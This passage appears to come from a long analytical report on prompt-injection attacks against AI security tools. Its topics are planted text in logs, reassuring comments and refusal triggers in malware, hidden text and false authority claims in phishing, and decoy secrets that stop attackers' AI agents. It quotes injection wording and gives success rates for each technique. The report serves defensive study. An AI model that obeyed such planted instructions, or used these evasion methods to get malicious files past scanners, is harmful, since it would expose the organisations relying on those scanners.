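Reading many entries together can also help the defender. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, the attacker tried to get the assistant to write a summary directing analysts to an email address the attacker controlled. This worked in 60.4% of runs when the assistant had 10 entries to draw on, one of them planted. With 50 entries it never worked, although the planted entry reached the model every time. Repeating the planted entry among 10 lowered the success rate to 13.6%, perhaps because the model treated the repetition as noise.

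These results come from 2,250 runs on five small, older open models, so the exact rates may not apply to the models that SOCs buy. They suggest that showing GPT-4o mini one entry at a time made the attack easier. But a SOC cannot count on large batches for protection, because an analyst investigating a suspicious login will often narrow the search to a few entries, and the attacker's are likely to be among them.

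### What newer models do

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and evidence about planted text goes out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simple simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would change 92% of labels under the simplest prompt, but the real figure was zero. Their own figures could mislead in the same way if applied to current models.

GPT-4o mini is also unusually easy to manipulate. In the general agent tests of *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against it in 33.8% of runs, compared with 8.4% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models are not always safer, though. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than GPT-4o mini, at 41.9%.

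*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the closest test of a current model. Canale simulated a large company's network and had Google's Gemini 4 decide which alerts analysts should see. The system prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data. He first planted fixed instructions, such as orders to classify the activity as benign. These never led Gemini 4 to close a case, and they made it rate some cases as more serious. They led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to close only one, despite its poor score in the general tests. The samples were small, but the results agree with Pandey and Bhujang's finding that plain orders rarely change a verdict.

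Canale then had another model write the planted text and try again after seeing the verdict. Without planted text, Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 attacks. The attacking model got it to close 4 of the remaining 24 (17%) on the first attempt, which doubled the missed attacks to eight. Up to three further attempts added no more. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%.

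The successful texts were cover stories. One described emergency access as routine maintenance and said the on-call security staff knew about it. Others used against Flash-Lite claimed that a team had authorised the activity or cited a ticket number. They resemble the false claims of authority that worked on GPT-4o mini. A warning to treat fields as data does little against them, because a false explanation is also data. An attacker can try this without seeing any verdicts, since all the successes against Gemini 4 came on the first attempt.

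Flash-Lite did much worse. It closed 19 of 46 attacks even when they contained no planted text, and the attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. But failed attempts can expose the attacker. Canale found that 85% of attempts against Flash-Lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4 made the model label the case malicious.

An informal test of open models supports the same conclusion. Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool* used 18 log events written in April 2026, eight of them with planted text. The best performer, Qwen 3.5 9B, flagged four of the eight as attempts to manipulate it, but it accepted a message that claimed to come from a security administrator and described the activity as an approved test. Nearly every model accepted the messages that relied on false authority, though the test is too small to rank the models.

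Several of these models also failed in the opposite way to GPT-4o mini's summaries, correctly describing a well-known exploit but rating it as informational because the attacker had called it a test or asked for that rating. A SOC would miss this attack if it read only the ratings, and would miss the attacks hidden by format imitation if it read only the summaries. Software could compare each rating with its summary and send any conflict to an analyst.

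A wrong verdict on one alert does not always hide the whole attack. Canale also tested Gemini 4 in a complete detection system, where the attacker wrote cover stories for seven attacks. The model closed the targeted alert in two. Both attacks had also set off another alert that the attacker could not reach, so analysts still had a chance to find them.

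## Malicious code and email that pass a model's inspection

An attacker controls only a few fields of a log entry but writes nearly all of a malicious program or phishing email, and so has more ways to get the program or email past a model. The attacker can add text claiming it is safe, hide the malicious part among harmless material, or satisfy whatever test the deployer told the model to apply. Strong models often recognize malware despite claims that it is safe, but they usually miss malicious code in very large files.

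### Malware that vouches for itself

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a program named Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the code contained a message telling any AI model that examined it to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. Skynet seemed half-finished. For example, it displayed the files it collected instead of sending them to anyone.

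A false explanation fools a model more often than an order does, as in the log experiments. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *ALIBI*, using malicious Windows programs. Their software extracted facts about each program, such as the system functions it called and any readable text inside it, and gave these to a model for a verdict. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of 50 programs malicious. Adding blunt orders to those 35 changed none of the verdicts to benign, while adding text that presented the program as part of a real security product changed 30.

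The false story worked because security software also monitors other programs, captures screens and starts with the computer, so the model could detect these behaviors in malware and still attribute them to a legitimate purpose. In a comparison of simpler stories, 40% of the programs passed as benign when the text described them as academic samples, 51% when it described them as penetration-testing tools and 83% when it described them as security products. The story fitted Linux malware less well, because much of that malware resembled the kind that takes over routers and cameras. Gemini classified 16 of 40 Linux samples as benign.

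Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, never called any of the 35 Windows programs benign. After the attack, GPT rated 25 of them less than malicious, and Claude 15. These figures overstate the attack's effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the programs by Gemini's original verdicts. GPT had already rated nine of its 25 as only suspicious before the attack, and Claude one of its 15. The false story therefore accounts for at most 16 of GPT's lower ratings and 14 of Claude's. A lower rating can still help an attacker, since analysts usually start with the files rated most serious.

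Telling Gemini to treat text inside a file as an unproven claim cut the number of benign verdicts from 29 to 15 of the 35. (An earlier run without this instruction gave 30.) Choi and colleagues tested no harmless programs, so it is unknown how many false alarms the instruction causes. It could lead Gemini to flag real security products, since they also describe themselves as security products.

Ordinary software can settle some of these claims without the model's judgment. Established vendors sign their programs with a cryptographic key, and an attacker who copies a vendor's name normally doesn't have the key. The software that extracts the evidence could check the signature and tell the model whether the claim is verified. Choi and colleagues recommend this but did not test it.

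### Reassuring comments in malicious scripts

In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat intelligence team, Cloudforce One, found a real attempt at this kind of persuasion. Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network, and checks them for abuse. One script for tunnelling internet traffic contained thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, written to assure AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. Computers ignore comments, which are notes in the code, so an attacker can add as many as they like without changing what the program does.

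Cloudflare (2026) tested whether reassuring comments could get malicious code past a model, using 100 scripts it had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Fifty-two were for phishing, 35 for proxies and tunnelling, seven for file hosting and six for streaming abuse. The team made 23 versions of each script, with up to 1,000 reassuring comments scattered between statements, and asked seven unnamed models for verdicts. Three were flagship ("frontier") models and four were cheaper, faster ones. The experiment took 18,400 calls. In an earlier, smaller trial that used only short snippets of code, the comments mostly made models more suspicious.

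| Model | Detection rate, no comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

With 20 comments, only one model's detection rate clearly fell, from 90% to 67%. Another model's rate fell by five percentage points, which could be chance with 100 scripts, and the other five models' rates stayed level or rose. With 1,000 comments, all three frontier models detected more scripts than they had with none. At 1,000 comments, switching from English to Russian raised one cheaper model's detection rate from 68% to 82%.

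Even the fall from 90% to 67% may be weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems. The model could read only 376 KB at a time, and 33 of the scripts were larger than 3 MB. To catch 90 of the 100, it must have flagged at least 23 of those 33, although it could read no more than about an eighth of each. The other models flagged at most about one in ten of these large scripts. Because Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, we can't tell whether the model recognised something in these files or tended to flag large ones. If it tended to flag large files, the comments mostly removed suspicion that had little basis.

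### Is there a "bypass zone"?

Cloudflare concludes that the number of comments matters less than their share of the file. When comments made up less than 1% of a script, the average detection rate was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for scripts with no added comments. When they made up more than 25%, the rate was about 98%. Cloudflare calls the range below 1% the "bypass zone" and argues that a few comments can bias a model towards a benign verdict without the model treating them as a sign of malice.

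This comparison is flawed because the share depends on the size of the script. Twenty comments may take up a noticeable part of a small script but almost none of a 4 MB one. The bypass zone therefore contains disproportionately many large scripts, and models miss most of the largest ones even without added comments. Comparing scripts of similar size avoids this problem.

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detection rate, no comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
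|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Adding twenty comments barely changed the average detection rate. Weighted by the number of scripts in each group, it was 66.8% with no comments and 66.9% with twenty.

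Script size alone can produce a detection rate close to the bypass zone's 53.3%. Excluding the 36 smallest scripts, the detection rate for the other 64 is 51.5% without added comments. The high detection rate when comments exceed 25% of a script has a similar explanation. Comments can easily reach that share only in small scripts, and models caught 96% of scripts under 500 KB even without comments.

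The comments may have had small effects in particular groups. Twenty comments raised detection by about five points among the smallest scripts and lowered it by about five among the largest. The seven-point drop between 500 KB and 1 MB is based on only three scripts. Cloudflare doesn't publish the mix of script sizes within each range of comment shares, so readers can't rule out an extra effect from subtle comments. Its pooled figures also seem to include an eighth model missing from the results table, because they include 789 valid answers for the original scripts, and seven models could give at most 700.

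### Why large files get through

A model can miss the malicious part of a large file because that part falls outside its context window. Even when the whole file fits, the model may overlook a few malicious lines among thousands of harmless ones. Cloudflare reports both problems, including cases in which models missed code that sent stolen data to the messaging service Telegram. The low detection rate for files above 3 MB doesn't show which problem was responsible, because none of the models could take in more than 2.8 MB.

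A large JavaScript file isn't suspicious in itself, because developers routinely combine their own code with the libraries it uses, and the result can run to several megabytes. An attacker can bundle malicious code with libraries in the same way. Obfuscation, which rewrites code to make it hard to read, also uses up the model's context window. In *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei et al., 2026), one common obfuscation tool turned a one-line program of 6 tokens into a 790-token program that did the same thing.

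They also describe a real case from June 2026. Attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The attackers encoded the malicious code as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers, which the program turned back into code when it ran. The file was 4.5 MB, and scanners often skip files of that size.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues at the security company Socket measured how often scanners skip files. They ran the largest tenth of a collection of package files, 512 in all, through two kinds of scanner with three models. Depending on the combination of scanner and model, only 69.1% to 85.7% of the files were analysed. A safe design would report a skipped file as unexamined and hold it for another check.

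The remedy is to shrink the file before the model reads it. *CASHEWS* decodes hidden code, separates the bundled libraries, picks out the statements that lead to risky operations and shortens long names and values. This raised the share of files analysed to between 98.8% and 100%, reduced the false-negative rate by up to 18.6 percentage points and cut the net cost of analysis by 34.6%. *MalTotal* (2026) reports that whole repositories and large files overflowed the models' context windows, while short extracts of the relevant code never did.

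Extraction is also vulnerable, because the tool has to decide what is relevant. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) notes that attackers can scatter malicious logic across a package, which makes the logic harder to see as a whole. An attacker who learns which operations an extraction tool looks for can also try to use different ones.

Cloudflare makes five recommendations for code reviewers that use models:

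- Remove comments before the analysis.
- When a script is too long, keep the working code and cut library code and standard text.
- Replace the names of variables with neutral ones, since a friendly name can also mislead.
- Ask a specific question, such as whether the script is for phishing, instead of whether it is abusive.
- Check any claims of safety against what the code does.

It publishes no test of these measures, but its data suggest that the second matters most. Removing comments would have restored detection in the one model they fooled, but would have done little about the 33 largest scripts, most of which passed inspection without any comments. Removing comments also discards evidence, as a log filter does, so a separate check should look for reassuring comments first. Such comments can disrupt even models they don't fool, and two frontier models sometimes gave unusable answers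 when given 1,000 comments.

### Hidden text in phishing emails

Phishing emails have to convince a person as well as get past a filter, so attackers hide the text meant for the filter. They can make the letters too small to see or the same colour as the background. The recipient sees an ordinary message, but a model that reads the email's source code also receives the hidden text.

Some attackers put instructions to the inspecting model in their emails. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text telling a language model to classify it as benign. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a subtler attempt. The added text was disguised as data from the user's browser and written as if an AI were already describing it.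 Their company, the email security firm Sublime, flagged these emails as malicious.

*Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* (Bertiger and Wescott) reports that openly worded commands account for less than 1% of the prompt injection that Sublime sees. Much more often, attackers pad a message with harmless text so that the whole message looks less like phishing. One scam about cloud storage contained a hidden Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance announcement contained a passage from a romance novel. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports that a single campaign promising shoppers gift cards and rewards has used hidden text in more than a million emails since April 2026.

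Sublime caught both of its examples, and Wescott said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* that "we did not see it work". But a security company mostly learns about the emails it catches, so its examples can't show how many others got through.

Attackers can also hide words from a filter by putting invisible characters inside them. Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) describes a campaign that did this to words such as "funding", breaking each word into pieces that a filter might not recognise. The campaign ran at high volume from February to May 2026 and sent more than 2 million messages on its busiest days. Microsoft's other checks, such as those on the reputation of senders and links, flagged over 99% of the messages without having to detect the invisible characters.

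Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports that hidden content is far more common in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail, so a filter can treat it as a warning sign. Microsoft converts messages to images and extracts the text, so its filters get roughly what the recipient would see, but this doesn't help against false claims in the visible text.

### False claims on phishing pages and in emails

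In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested whether planted text could help fake login pages get past four models. Each of the 2,000 pages imitated one of ten brands, such as Amazon or Microsoft, and contained one of 25 messages in one of eight places. Some messages claimed that the page belonged to a university's security training. Others gave the model a new role, or tried to make it refuse, produce an unusable answer or do unnecessary work. The pages' addresses were random letters, which should have made them easy to identify as fake, and all four models caught every page that had no planted text.

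The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of 250 harmless websites that the models wrongly flagged. A refusal or an unusable answer counts as a successful attack.

| Model | Attack success, simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Full defence | Harmless sites flagged, simple prompt | Harmless sites flagged, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
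| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

False claims about the purpose of the page were the most effective kind of message. With the simple prompt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok. GPT-5 performed much better with a more detailed prompt explaining how to inspect the page's address, appearance and code, but Grok performed worse.

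The full defence marked the page as untrusted and warned the model about claims such as "research" or "education". It also looked up the brand's real web addresses, which the attacker can't change, and checked that the answer had the right form. With this defence, GPT-5 resisted almost all attacks on the artificial pages without flagging more harmless sites, but Gemma began to flag a quarter of the harmless sites. On 25 real phishing pages with planted text, the defence cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 to 8.9%, from 52.0% with the simple prompt.

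Attackers can also add a false claim to an email that another system has already checked it. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and can't write text. Without any attack, Jev caught 62% of phishing emails, compared with 77% to 81% for three general-purpose GLM models. Of the phishing emails it had caught, Jev missed 19% when they included a forged moderation result, 24% when they included a forged result from an earlier filter, and 29% when they included both. The forgery had to state a verdict on the email, because claiming authority was not enough.

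The same forgeries never got a harmful request past Jev when it moderated requests to a chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that moderation gives the model a clear rule to check, while detecting phishing requires an overall judgment of the sender, links and tone. Even so, a model that only classifies isn't necessarily safer. When phishing emails included a claim that they were training examples, Llama Guard 3, a model built as a safety filter, missed 62% of those it had previously flagged.

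### Rules that tell attackers what to supply

Attackers can also design an email to pass a clear rule. Suppose a company tells its email model that the best sign of phishing is a link to a different domain from the sender's. This catches many ordinary phishing emails, because criminals often send from one domain and put the fake page on another. But an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the email and the fake page.

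Litvak (2026) tested such a rule in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*. He used Gemini 3 Flash to write the text of 2,000 emails, half of them phishing emails with real malicious links. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged every email under ten system prompts, which gave 220,000 judgments. In 73 of the phishing emails, the sender and the link had the same domain. The table shows average detection rates for four of the prompts.

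| System prompt | Other phishing emails | Phishing emails with matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Rely mainly on whether the domains match | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| The same rule, with a warning not to trust the email's content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Put security first and be cautious | 93.1% | 96.6% |

The rule greatly improved detection of ordinary phishing but halved detection when the attacker made the domains match. The models could recognise these emails, since they caught 81.2% of them with almost no instructions, but the rule led them to disregard warning signs. In one case Grok 4.1 remarked on a strange web address, but wrote that it "does not override domain consistency". Litvak also searched 281 of the longer explanations the models gave for emails they let through. Nearly all contained phrases that suggested this reasoning, though some phrases were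 as vague as "no red flags". The models cited domain consistency in 65% of the explanations.

Detection rates tended to fall most for the models that followed the rule most closely. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 98.7% on other phishing to 30.1% on emails with matching domains, while Qwen 3 235B's barely changed, from 97.1% to 94.5%. Qwen kept checking other signs even though it was prompted to concentrate on one. Only 73 phishing emails had matching domains, so each model's rate on them has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points, but this doesn't affect the overall pattern.

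The cautious prompt in the table reduced missed phishing, but it also made the models block 57% of legitimate emails on average. A prompt that stressed efficiency blocked 26% of legitimate emails but let 55% of phishing through. For GPT-4o mini, changing only the prompt moved the share of phishing that got through from under 1% to 97%.

Some models seemed to avoid this trade-off under the domain rule, flagging very few legitimate emails, but this was largely because of how Litvak had built the test. The two domains matched in 98.4% of his legitimate emails, whereas in real life colleagues often share links to Google Docs or Zoom. When he tried 100 legitimate emails with different domains, GPT-4o mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%.

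### Can a better prompt fix the rule?

Litvak next kept the rule but allowed the models to block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. Ten of the eleven models then caught more of the 73 emails, but the share of legitimate emails they blocked varied widely. GPT-4o mini's detection rate rose from 30.1% to 76.7%, and it blocked 8.2% of legitimate emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6% of legitimate emails, too many for a usable filter. Deployers therefore need to test a prompt with the model that will use it.

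Litvak also argues that better prompts can improve detection only to a point, because an email doesn't show who owns a domain or how old it is. GPT-4o mini called one attacker's domain "established", apparently because the name sounded plausible. As evidence, he gave three models ten of the hardest emails again, and between seven and nine got past each model. This is weak evidence of a limit, since he chose those ten because they had already got past the same three models under the same prompt. His reasoning is still sound, because looking up the domain's age or the company's past dealings with the sender would give the model information that the email doesn't contain. He did not test such lookups.

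His experiment also left out information that real filters have, such as proof of which domain sent the message. That proof would stop an attacker from faking someone else's address, but not from sending email from their own domain.

### How attackers find out what a model looks for

Even without seeing a company's system prompt, an attacker can guess that it tells the model to compare domains, because this is a standard check. Some vendors publish their criteria. For example, the company that makes Jev posts online a list of questions it recommends for screening requests to chatbots, so attackers can read what the model will be asked. When the criteria aren't public, attackers can experiment until they learn what gets through.

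*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) automated this kind of experiment against email assistants, which decide what to do with a message and can draft a reply. Six assistants caught every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. The researchers then had one model write new phishing emails while a second model revised the first one's instructions based on how an assistant responded. They excluded fake system messages and orders to ignore instructions, so the emails had to rely on ordinary deception.

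Four of the six assistants did much worse against the revised emails. Those built on Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5 often missed the phishing and complied with its requests, while those built on Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 often missed it but complied less often. The assistants built on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still did well. The researchers also used what they had learned to write one general set of instructions, which they tested on nine other assistants. Four of these caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%.

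The most successful emails presented the request as the next step in work already under way. One thanked the recipient for an update on a software project and then asked for the password-like token the project needed. When Tan and colleagues replaced the appeal to ongoing work with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100% and Gemini's from 67% to 100%. Judging by the percentages, each test probably used only about a dozen phishing emails, so the exact rates are uncertain.

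These assistants are less specialised than a company's phishing filter, but the results show why a good score on old emails is weak evidence that either will catch new ones. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 could detect phishing with over 90% accuracy but were still vulnerable to planted instructions, rewording and attacks in other languages. Attackers can also leave out the signs that security training has long taught people to look for, such as urgent demands from people in authority.

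## Text that makes a model refuse or stop

A refusal trigger lets an attacker stop a model before it gives a verdict on a file, without having to convince it that the file is safe. Skynet contained text requesting a clean verdict, but the attackers behind several malware samples from 2026 instead included text about subjects such as nuclear weapons, hoping that a model would refuse to continue.

Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the surrounding software handles it. For example, a company's scanner might send each new software package to a model and block the package if the reply contains the word "malicious". If the model refuses or returns an empty reply, the word is missing and the package goes through. A scanner that allowed only packages the model called benign would block it.

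In a SOC, one trigger can also stop the analysis of other material. If software puts 50 log entries into the context window together and one contains a trigger, a refusal leaves all 50 without a verdict.

### How a model comes to stop

Safety training can make the model itself refuse. If the scanned text contains what looks like a request for help with a weapon, the model may decline that request instead of answering the analyst's question. The scanner's software treats the refusal like any other finished answer.

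A filter that the provider runs alongside the model can also block the answer. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) reports seeing this in tests for the software company JFrog. The model had begun to point out the suspicious code and the planted text when the filter replaced its partial answer with a refusal. Such a filter checks the whole input, so a trigger can work anywhere in the file. Attackers still have a reason to put it at the top, because an agent that reads the file in parts may then stop before it reaches any code.

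Until Anthropic disabled it in about May 2026, a single published string could cause a block of this kind in the company's models. Anthropic had documented the string so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that one copy could keep forcing refusals until someone removed it, because many applications resend the whole conversation with each new question. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) reports that someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page, and an agent's session ended every time its scheduled job fetched the page. The leaked code of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, also contained such a string, meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it.

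A model may also stop because planted text makes its session appear to have failed. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Macs and contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failed operations. As in format imitation, the messages copy the markers that a triage tool might place around its data. SentinelLABS links the program to North Korea with high confidence.

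SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and did not report testing the messages on a model, so the case shows only intent. No conventional scanner on VirusTotal flagged the file at the time, but the messages target language models, so this isn't evidence that they worked. This trick should also be the easiest to defeat, because a triage tool can check whether the disk is full, and if a model reports a crash on a healthy machine, the analyst has a reason to look at the file.

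### Triggers in real malware

In June 2026, Socket found refusal triggers in the Hades campaign, which spread through PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. SC Media reports that Socket first identified 37 malicious files across 19 packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* then added 23 more, including malicious versions of real packages that scientists use to study genes and diseases. The campaign's main program steals passwords, access keys and other secrets from developers' computers. It opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about biological and nuclear weapons.

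Socket concludes that the comment was meant for AI scanners and could make poorly designed ones refuse. It reports no test on a model, so its findings also show only intent. It adds that ordinary detection rules still work, as do tools that decode the program or watch how it behaves.

In the same campaign, the attackers wrote some of their text to get a favourable verdict instead. The security company ESET notes that researchers at StepSecurity found instructions telling a model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

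ESET found a simpler trigger in a script used against a target in Ukraine and named the technique GuardBreaker. A comment in the script contains a request for help with a nuclear weapon, while the working code downloads and installs another malicious program. The script came from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) says the group has passed targets on to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET doesn't report that any scanner stopped, or that the target had an AI scanner.

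ESET thinks the group added the comment in case the target's defences included an AI system. This is likely, since the group has also checked victims' machines for conventional analysis tools. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of how well the attackers expected it to work.

Attackers also copy such comments from each other. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) studied 84 malware samples from four families for Cisco Talos, all containing text aimed at AI analysis. The earliest family had a comment saying that the file was harmless and needed no analysis. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers. In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That figure covers both text meant to trigger a refusal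 and text meant to persuade the model that the file was benign.

### Which models stopped

Cohen's test is the clearest evidence that a trigger from real malware can work. His sample came from a wave of Shai-Hulud attacks related to Hades, and its opening text resembled classified documents about weapon systems. He gave it to several models through chatbots, the programming interfaces (APIs) that automated scanners use, and Claude Code, as well as on a local machine.

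Claude stopped in every setting. Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but a filter blocked its answer over the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. A company that tested the file in Gemini's chatbot before building a scanner on the API would have wrongly expected the scanner to identify the malware. Cohen doesn't give model versions or the number of runs, and warns that the results will change as providers adjust their filters.

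Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports one informal test of Hades itself, in which a user of X asked Claude Fable to scan the file and the chat was paused.

An earlier experiment found no such effect. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, added text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to a harmless JavaScript program and gave it to Claude Opus 4.6. The model treated the text as unused code or prompt injection and continued. These were single runs on one program. The results may differ from Cohen's because he used a newer Claude model with a stricter filter, or because his sample's wording was more effective.

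Guzmán Lorenzo recorded refusals from both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in all three runs on code with functions that would do something malicious if they ran. On code with no malicious functions, a prompt that presented the task as security work also produced refusals in all five runs, compared with none out of five for a plain request.

These refusal counts are hard to apply to a malware scanner. Guzmán Lorenzo's software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "malware" or "do not run", but for a scanner, a warning not to run a file is a successful detection. He checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the software each time.

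Attackers could also use software to search for better triggers. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a program that combined eight ways of altering code, tested the results on models and kept revising the most disruptive versions. It succeeded up to 70% of the time against a group of seven models, including GPT-4o. Success included cases where a model misunderstood the code as well as cases where it refused to analyse it. In a preliminary test on two small coding models, triggers alone caused refusals in fewer than half of each model's 30 answers.

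Rao and colleagues designed their program to help companies keep AI from copying proprietary code. If companies adopt it, scanners will find refusal triggers in legitimate software too. A trigger is therefore a good reason to inspect a file, but it doesn't prove that the file is malicious.

### Decoys that stop an attacker's agent

Defenders can plant triggers too, because an attacker's agent has to read what it finds in the network it breaks into. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces the general idea to late 2024, when researchers put instructions for AI agents in honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate use. Some instructions were meant to make an agent reveal itself, and others to make it sabotage its own attack.

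Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, tried refusal triggers instead. Its decoys already raised an alert when an intruder touched them, but AI agents work so fast that the alert left defenders little time. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in Tracebit's previous study, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes.

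Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes an experiment in a cloud account built with about 300 resources and enough security mistakes to allow ten kinds of attack. The researchers gave an agent a key with few privileges and told it to explore fully, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and avoid notice. In some runs, the account also contained one decoy secret, which looked like a stored password or key but held a refusal trigger.

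| Model | What the agent achieved | No decoy | Decoy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | At least one attack | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
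| All five | At least one attack | 91% | 15% |

Tracebit scored 152 runs, counting those with and without the decoy. An even split would put about 76 runs in each group, or about 15 per model, and the percentages fit roughly that size (93% could be 14 runs out of 15). If the split was even, agents gained administrator access about 43 times without the decoy and four times with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The results for single models are less certain. If Opus 4.8 failed in 15 runs out of 15, its true success rate could still be as high as about 20%.

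The comparison also does not isolate the trigger's effect, because the runs without a trigger had no decoy. An ordinary decoy might have distracted some agents from the real targets, but this is unlikely to explain most of the effect, since Tracebit had used ordinary decoys before and found that agents kept working.

Different models needed different triggers. Text about dangerous biology stopped Opus and Gemini, while Chinese text about subjects politically sensitive in China stopped the Chinese models. Most triggers that worked in a short prompt failed in a real attack, where the agent had already read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit tested many candidates on agents in a smaller simulated account and kept the best, so the results show what tuned text can do to these particular models, and a new model could need different text.

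### How attackers could get around the decoys

In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) points out that the method works only on agents with safety measures, and he expects more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit has not tested models altered to remove their safety training. It also couldn't test Claude Fable, whose filters blocked the attack work completely, and it has no results for OpenAI's models.

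Even a model with safety training may be harder to stop if the attacker runs it privately. Tracebit used the Chinese models through Chinese providers, and its illustration of a DeepSeek run shows the provider ending the run with a content error. This suggests that a provider's filter caused at least some of the stops. An attacker who ran the same model on their own hardware would avoid that filter.

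Attackers can also filter what their agents read. A commenter on Schneier's post predicts that attackers will notice their agents stopping, check the logs and remove the text that stopped them. Prompts can also help agents avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an attacking agent identified honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, up from 19% without the list.

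A decoy can still be useful if its trigger fails. No agent in Tracebit's experiment completed an attack without setting off an alert. Recognising the trap may also make an agent less dangerous. Cox reports that agents warned about possible deception were much less likely to do the worst damage. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes decoys with no planted instructions, so the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to a prompt. These decoys can also catch human intruders, whom a refusal trigger wouldn't stop.

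Planted triggers can also stop the defender's own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the company doesn't use, and argues that an agent doing ordinary maintenance will usually read only the secret it needs. That argument is less reassuring for a security agent whose job is to search the whole account.

### Should models refuse less?

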